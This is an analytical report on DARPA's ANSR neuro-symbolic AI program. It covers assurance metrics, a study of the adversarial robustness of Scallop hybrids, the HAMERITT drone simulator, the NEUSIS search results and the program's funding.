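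DARPA wanted to score trustworthiness on two dimensions. The first is whether a system still performs acceptably when events diverge from the planned scenario, which an evaluator can test by changing the scenario and comparing the results. The second is how transparent and predictable the system's behavior is, given the assurance arguments and evidence, and this has no obvious unit of measurement. DARPA admitted that trustworthiness is "challenging to quantify" and made measuring it a research topic for TA4. Its list of measures for the second phase includes "assurance validity", which could mean how often a system's behavior matches the predictions in its assurance case.

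### The targets

DARPA's two main targets were an "order of magnitude improvement over current baselines" and a drop in performance of less than 5% when the evaluator varied the meaning of a scene.

The mission measures centered on the common operating picture, a shared, continually updated map of who and what is in an area. DARPA wanted to measure how complete, accurate and timely this map was, how efficiently the drone scanned the area, and how much human effort it needed. For comparison, DARPA chose a remotely piloted drone with the best machine learning of the time. It projected that such a system would recognize objects in images with 60% accuracy, given a moderate amount of training data, and estimated the best accuracy for recognizing activities at 30–40% or less.

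A tenfold improvement makes sense for human effort, but accuracy can't rise tenfold from 60%. Cutting errors tenfold would raise accuracy to 96%. DARPA doesn't specify in the announcement's prose whether it meant this.

The 5% limit is also ambiguous, because the prose doesn't say whether it is relative. If accuracy falls from 80% to 75.5%, the loss is 4.5 percentage points, which meets the target, but it is 5.6% of the original accuracy, which exceeds the limit. The size of the variation probably matters more than which reading is used. Replacing one car with a van is a much easier test than filling the street with people, and DARPA left that choice to the evaluator, along with refining the metrics and identifying the baselines. This is better than leaving these decisions to the builders, but it means a result such as "ten times better" needs a description of the comparison.

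DARPA wrote that its metrics "may serve" as a basis for deciding whether progress justified more funding, and that it wanted to leave proposers flexibility, so these targets were not strict pass marks.

### Whether symbolic structure helps

TA2 assumes that symbols make a system easier to assure, and many researchers agree. For example, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) argue in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* that perception systems should detect objects and the relationships between them, so that they can use context as people do.

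Vanderbilt University was more guarded in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, a description of its own ANSR project. It expected hybrid AI's claimed advantages in verifiability, safety and performance to hold for engineered systems, but wrote that they "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". Its assurance plan relied heavily on statistics. The team would automatically generate difficult missions, use them for training and as evidence, combine the evidence in a probabilistic framework, and keep updating the risk estimate during flight.

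The most direct test of the premise comes from outside the program. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) examines Scallop, a programming language that connects a neural network to a logic program. The researchers worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which funded the study with its own research money. To add handwritten digits in Scallop, the network estimates the probability of each digit and the program does the addition. Training errors pass back through the program to the network, so the system can learn from the correct sums without labels for the individual digits. For comparison, the researchers trained purely neural systems built on the same kind of image or audio network.

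They then attacked both kinds of system, using full knowledge of each to calculate small input changes meant to make it fail. The table shows the results, as ranges where they trained several hybrid versions.

| Task | Accuracy: neural | Accuracy: hybrid | Share of accuracy lost under attack: neural | Share of accuracy lost under attack: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99.1% | 10.4–11.3% |
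| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31.4% | 7.1–9.0% |
| Classify photos of animals and vehicles | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% |
| Identify leaves by shape, edge and texture | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
| Trace whether a path connects two dots | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71.3% | 97.1–99.0% |
| Recognize spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% |

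The hybrid systems were much better at arithmetic and counting. The counting result is more informative because both kinds of system were accurate at counting before the attack, whereas the neural system had barely learned to add five digits. The hybrids also lost about half as much accuracy as the neural system when the researchers corrupted the counting images with effects such as fog and blur. So writing down the exact rule seems to help a lot when people know it.

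Elsewhere the symbols helped little or did harm. For the photos, the researchers supplied a table of facts, such as that cats have retractable claws and trucks have wheels, but the hybrids were less accurate and just as easy to attack. The leaf and speech hybrids were easier to attack. In the worst case, the speech hybrids' stated confidence was also further from their real accuracy, which makes it less reliable for estimating risk.

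The hybrids did not reliably need less data either, although scarce data was one of DARPA's reasons for wanting them. With 5% of the training data, the hybrid added three digits with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for the neural system. On photos, the hybrid was less accurate than the neural system, at 30.1% compared with 41.1%.

The path-tracing result is the most worrying for TA2. The network was supposed to locate the dots and path segments, and the logic program would then compute whether they were connected. When Richards and colleagues plotted the network's outputs, they found that it was instead encoding the answer by switching on or off a single "dot" that was unrelated to the dots in the image. Under attack, the hybrid system's accuracy fell to about 2% or less, compared with about 21% for the neural system.

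The researchers could see this shortcut because they could plot the system's symbols, an advantage over a purely neural system. They couldn't have detected it from the system's accuracy. But the symbols didn't prevent the shortcut, and a formal check of the logic program wouldn't have found it, because the program was correct. The study doesn't establish that the shortcut caused the vulnerability. The leaf and speech hybrids also did worse under attack, and the researchers reported no shortcuts in those.

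Scallop is only one design, and the study used small networks and academic data sets. People wrote the logic programs in advance, so the study didn't test DARPA's training loop, in which the system would discover its own symbolic description. The loop might avoid some of these problems, but it would also give the system more freedom to invent symbols that don't mean what they appear to mean.

Similar concerns were still current in October 2026. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue for placing an explicit symbolic description of the world between the learned parts of a machine and the parts that engineers can verify, but warn against treating it as "unquestionable ground truth". They say a perception system that reports a pedestrian should also report its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions in which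 it is reliable, and be able to return "unknown". They list how to make such descriptions accurate and how to combine evidence as open research problems. DARPA had given TA2 much the same problems four years earlier.

### Proof in CLARA

DARPA's newer CLARA program defines assurance more narrowly than ANSR, in terms of logical proof. ANSR accepts whatever evidence a team can justify, including statistics from simulations. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, CLARA funds methods that combine learning with automated reasoning, and a software library that engineers can use to assemble the results. DARPA thought existing examples gave "preliminary hope" that such systems were possible, but had significant limitations and had yet to overcome problems of applicability and tractability.

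Engineers can combine any number of proofs without weakening the guarantee, whereas reliability falls when they combine ten parts that each work 99% of the time. But a proof depends on its premises, and in the path-tracing task the premise that "dot" meant an actual dot was false. Finding such errors requires tests on real inputs, which ANSR's approach allows for. Proof is therefore better suited to a banking regulation, where the inputs are already statements, than to a crowded street seen through a drone's camera.

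## The drone mission and what the teams built, 2023 to 2026

ANSR's test case is a surveillance flight over a crowded city. For this test, Technical Area 3 (TA3) had to give the other teams a drone with basic navigation software, a simulated version of the drone, background knowledge such as maps, and a set of problems to solve. Systems & Technology Research (STR), a Massachusetts company, took on the job with Microsoft as its partner.

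### The mission

In 2022, soldiers who wanted to know what was happening in a district either went there or flew a drone by remote control. DARPA pointed out that the drone only sent back video. The operator had to tell fighters from civilians, work out what people were doing, decide where to look next, and keep the drone safe and hard to spot.

DARPA wanted the operator to do no more than mark an area on a map. The drone would then plan its own flight and gradually build the common operating picture, which had to show friendly, hostile and neutral people and vehicles, along with safe and dangerous routes. DARPA expected the drone to reason with knowledge that cameras don't provide, including street maps, how vehicles move, and the rules of engagement, which state when soldiers may use force.

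The planned aircraft would also carry an "effects payload", to shorten the time between spotting something and acting on it. In military language, an effect is whatever a force does to a target, from jamming a radio to firing a weapon. DARPA doesn't name the payload in its description of the mission, but says that a human "on-the-loop" gates its use. This is slightly ambiguous, because someone on the loop usually supervises a machine and can intervene, but "gates" suggests that the human has to approve the payload's use, as someone "in the loop" does for each action.

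DARPA called such an aircraft "quintessentially" safety-critical and said it needed strong guarantees that it would avoid collisions and perform its mission. The map's accuracy also matters, because a supervisor deciding whether to use the payload may rely on what the drone has reported. A civilian whom the drone labels as hostile is therefore in much more danger than if the drone only took pictures.

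### Three phases

DARPA planned 18 months of work on separate parts of the mission, 15 months to combine them into a complete system, and 15 months that would end in live exercises at military sites, with feedback from soldiers.

The first phase had three "threads", each of which simplified part of the task. In one, the drone chose safe maneuvers while the simulator gave it perfect perception. In another, it recognized activities and interpreted the scene while a person guided the flight. In the third, it built the common operating picture with both perfect perception and human guidance. Dividing the work this way makes it easier to trace a failure to its source, but it also hides problems in how the parts interact, because a drone with perfect perception never needs to fly around a car for a better look.

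DARPA told proposers to budget for a start on January 5, 2023. On that plan, the first phase would end in July 2024, the second in October 2025 and the third in January 2027. The public evidence about the actual dates is incomplete. DARPA didn't announce the teams until September 25, 2023, but some had probably started earlier, because the award numbers for Monash University and the Johns Hopkins laboratory both contain the code for fiscal 2023, which began in October 2022.

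A paper from September 2024 mentions an "interim" evaluation in the first phase and treats the second phase as still to come. This suggests the program was at least a couple of months late, although the researchers may have written the paper some time before it was published.

### HAMERITT, the simulator

That paper describes the simulator, HAMERITT (Hybrid AI Mission Environment for Rapid Training and Testing). Keno, Pioch and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy*, explain that existing drone simulators lacked the kind of context that symbolic reasoning needs. HAMERITT supplies camera images, distances to objects and the drone's own movements, as other simulators do, but it adds symbolic information about the mission:

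- Areas of interest, where the target should be. The drone can fly outside them.
- Keep-out zones, which the drone must not enter. Some apply only at certain times.
- Location priors, which are probabilities that the target is in each part of an area.
- Spatial relations between the target and its surroundings, such as "a white garage with one door is to the right of the car".

A drone might have to find a particular blue Chevy Impala in a square mile of city that contains several. A neural network might find them all but be unable to tell which one the operator wants. Knowing that the car has a garage to its right would identify it, but using that clue takes reasoning. HAMERITT defines "right" from the car's point of view, so the system has to work out which way the car is facing.

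Scenario designers can also use the symbolic information to make a search harder. In one example, they close two streets to the drone just when the target cars will be driving along them, so it has to find the cars elsewhere on their routes. Other scenarios involve pursuit. In one, two pedestrians chase a red car, and the drone must then follow the car and find it again if it drops out of view.

HAMERITT lets teams train perception and maneuvering separately. For perception training, a path planner computes a safe route in advance that guarantees a view of every target. For maneuvering training, the simulator provides a target's exact location as soon as the target enters a camera's frame.

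For the program's first evaluation, HAMERITT generated more than 9,000 scenario variations. They differed in the drone's position, altitude and path, the weather, the foliage and the camera noise, and some had moving targets. But they all took place in one suburban neighborhood, so the set is better suited to testing robustness to fog and snow than generalization to a new city. STR planned to move to a denser city later and add tasks such as tracking and avoiding.

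HAMERITT gives the teams symbolic information, in the form of location priors and scene descriptions, in a ready-made format, but DARPA wanted the soldier only to mark an area. In a real operation, somebody would have to write the rest of this information, or the drone would have to work without it.

### NEUSIS, a complete search system

Monash University used HAMERITT to test a complete search mission. *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which ANSR funded. The drone has five minutes to search a simulated neighborhood of 500 by 500 meters for up to four cars, each with a short description such as "red SUV". That isn't enough time to cover every area of interest. The cars are sedans or SUVs in eight colors, and decoys that match a description may be parked outside the area.

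NEUSIS has three parts:

1. Perception, called GRiD. A large language model writes a short program that calls on several vision tools. One finds possible cars in the image, another outlines them, and another judges their type and color. GRiD then uses the depth camera to calculate where each car is in three dimensions.
2. A world model. It throws out detections that break physical rules, such as a car inside a wall or high above the ground. It combines repeated sightings of the same car, taking account of how uncertain each one is, and reports the car once its confidence passes a threshold.
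3. Planning, called SNaC. An optimizer uses the location priors, the sizes of the areas and the distances between them to decide which areas to visit, in what order and for how long. A standard route-finding algorithm then gets the drone there around obstacles and keep-out zones. Within an area, the drone keeps heading for the nearest point it hasn't visited.

For comparison, the researchers used YOLO-World, a neural network that finds objects from a text description, and Fields2Cover, a route planner designed for farm vehicles. Both components were originally selected for ANSR.

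They scored the systems in two main ways. The success rate is the share of target cars that the system reports within 5 meters of their true position. The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of reports that are correct, with recall (R), the share of targets found:

```
F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)
```

NEUSIS had a success rate of 61.8%, compared with 29.6% for the baseline. Its offline F1, which is the F1 score for the mission's final report, was 52.1, compared with 4.4 for the baseline.

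The success rate roughly doubled, while F1 rose about twelvefold. The gains differ because the success rate hardly penalizes false reports. A system that keeps reporting cars will get some right by luck, and Cai and colleagues say this inflated the baseline's success rate. NEUSIS's gain in F1 exceeded the tenfold improvement DARPA hoped for, but its gain in success rate fell far short.

F1 is the better guide to the quality of a common operating picture because it penalizes false entries, which make a map less useful. NEUSIS had an offline precision of 59.8%, so roughly four in ten of its final reports were wrong. That error rate might be tolerable in a search for a missing person, where someone can check each sighting, but it is high for an aircraft with an effects payload.

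### Where the improvement came from

The researchers also swapped the components one at a time:

| Planner | Perception | World model | Success rate | Offline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields2Cover | YOLO-World | No | 29.6% | 4.4 |
| SNaC | YOLO-World | No | 31.7% | 6.2 |
| Fields2Cover | GRiD | No | 36.2% | 24.4 |
| Fields2Cover | GRiD | Yes | 36.3% | 30.6 |
| SNaC | GRiD | No | 40.3% | 41.3 |
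| SNaC | GRiD | Yes | 61.8% | 52.1 |

The world model added almost nothing to the success rate with the farm planner, but more than 21 percentage points with SNaC. Cai and colleagues observe that the drone sees each car from more directions on SNaC's routes, which gives it more evidence. If that is the explanation, how the drone flies affects how well it can reason, and testing each part in isolation would miss the effect.

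Most of the world model's benefit to the success rate came from its simplest component, the physical checks. A version with only these checks reached 59.8%, and adding the statistical combination of sightings raised this to 61.8%. The statistics mattered more for the reports the drone made during flight, raising F1 from 42.6 to 54.1. This is encouraging for hybrid AI, since a few explicit rules about possible car locations seem to have prevented many mistakes.

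However, the researchers gave the world model a ground-truth map of the fixed obstacles, including every wall and tree. A system can easily reject a car inside a wall if it knows exactly where the walls are. The planner used the same map to find its routes. A map of a real city would have errors, and it might be badly out of date if the city had been damaged. The researchers list the reliance on accurate maps, positions and depth measurements as a limitation, but they didn't test what happens when these are wrong.

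The way GRiD places cars on the map also helps explain the large gain in F1, apart from neuro-symbolic reasoning. The baseline looks up the distance at the center of the box that YOLO-World draws around a car. If a branch is in front of the car at that point, the drone places the car in the tree. GRiD instead outlines the car and averages the positions of all the points within the outline.

The researchers tested an early version of GRiD that used the center of the box, with SNaC and no world model. Its offline F1 was 5.4, slightly worse than YOLO-World's 6.2 with the same planner. Switching from the center to the average raised GRiD's score to 25.3, the largest jump from any single change to GRiD. Newer vision models raised it to 30.7, and training the color and type classifiers for this task raised it to 41.3.

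YOLO-World could use the same method of locating cars without any symbolic reasoning, so the twelvefold figure probably overstates what the hybrid design contributed. But the locating method doesn't explain the whole gap. In the reports made during flight, the early version of GRiD used the cruder method and still scored an F1 of 30.1, compared with 8.2 for YOLO-World.

The evidence for explicit planning is stronger. In a separate test, the researchers gave the drone perfect perception of cars within 25 meters, so that only the planning varied. The drone found 20.8% of the targets when it visited the areas in random order. Choosing areas according to the location priors raised this to 43.8%, and optimizing the order and the time spent in each raised it to 53.5%. SNaC's own method of covering an area added only one more percentage point.

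These gains depend on informative priors. An opponent who guessed the drone's priors could park the car in the least likely area, which the drone might never reach. Oddly, the finished planner did worse with perfect perception (54.5%) than the full system did with real perception (61.8%). The 25-meter limit may explain this, since a camera can recognize a car from farther away.

Cai and colleagues don't say how many scenarios they ran, and their tables have no error margins. The difference between 61.8% and 29.6% is unlikely to be due to chance unless they ran very few scenarios, but the smaller differences may well be. They also don't report whether the drone ever entered a keep-out zone, which its route planner should prevent.

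NEUSIS is useful evidence that a hybrid system can handle a simplified version of the mission, but it is a weaker test of the deep integration DARPA wanted. The system joins large pretrained models in a pipeline, and ordinary symbolic software filters their output and plans the flight. The drone's route affects what the networks see next, but the world model doesn't change how they interpret it. All the targets were cars, so the test didn't involve identifying hostile people or working out what anyone was doing.

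### Money, and the live exercise

DARPA's spending on ANSR rose from $9.6 million in fiscal 2023 to $14 million in 2024 and $19 million in 2025. The agency requested $4 million for 2026, which would bring the four-year total to $46.6 million. Forecast International took these figures from the Defense Department's June 2025 budget justification. Its analyst attributes the drop to a budget reorganization and, "likely", to the program nearing completion.

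The drop is a little surprising because the original plan put most of the live-flight phase in fiscal 2026, and flying real drones at military sites usually costs more than running simulations. DARPA may have paid for the flights with money from earlier years or from another part of its budget, or it may have scaled them back. The budget figures alone don't show which.

The independent evaluation also looks small. DARPA ordered testing and evaluation from the Johns Hopkins laboratory without competition. HigherGov's record of the order, *HR001122D0001-HR001123F0015*, lists an estimated average of eight full-time staff. Eight people could run a good test program, but this one had to cover work from as many as nine other organizations.

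Public evidence about physical drones is limited. In 2024 STR named the Sentinel, a small drone made by ModalAI, as an example of the aircraft it had in mind, and planned field tests to see whether algorithms trained in HAMERITT would work outside it. It also planned to feed the common operating picture into TAK, mapping software that soldiers and police already use. Vanderbilt University describes a project on dependable AI for drones and other vehicles that is building real-world prototypes, but its connection to ANSR is unclear. The ANSR-funded papers on probabilistic circuits and automata report no flights.

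As of early December 2026, no public account of the live exercise appears to exist. The program has another month to run on its original schedule, and any delay to the earlier phases would push the exercise into 2027. DARPA may also have held the exercise without publicizing it, which wouldn't be unusual for a test of military surveillance.
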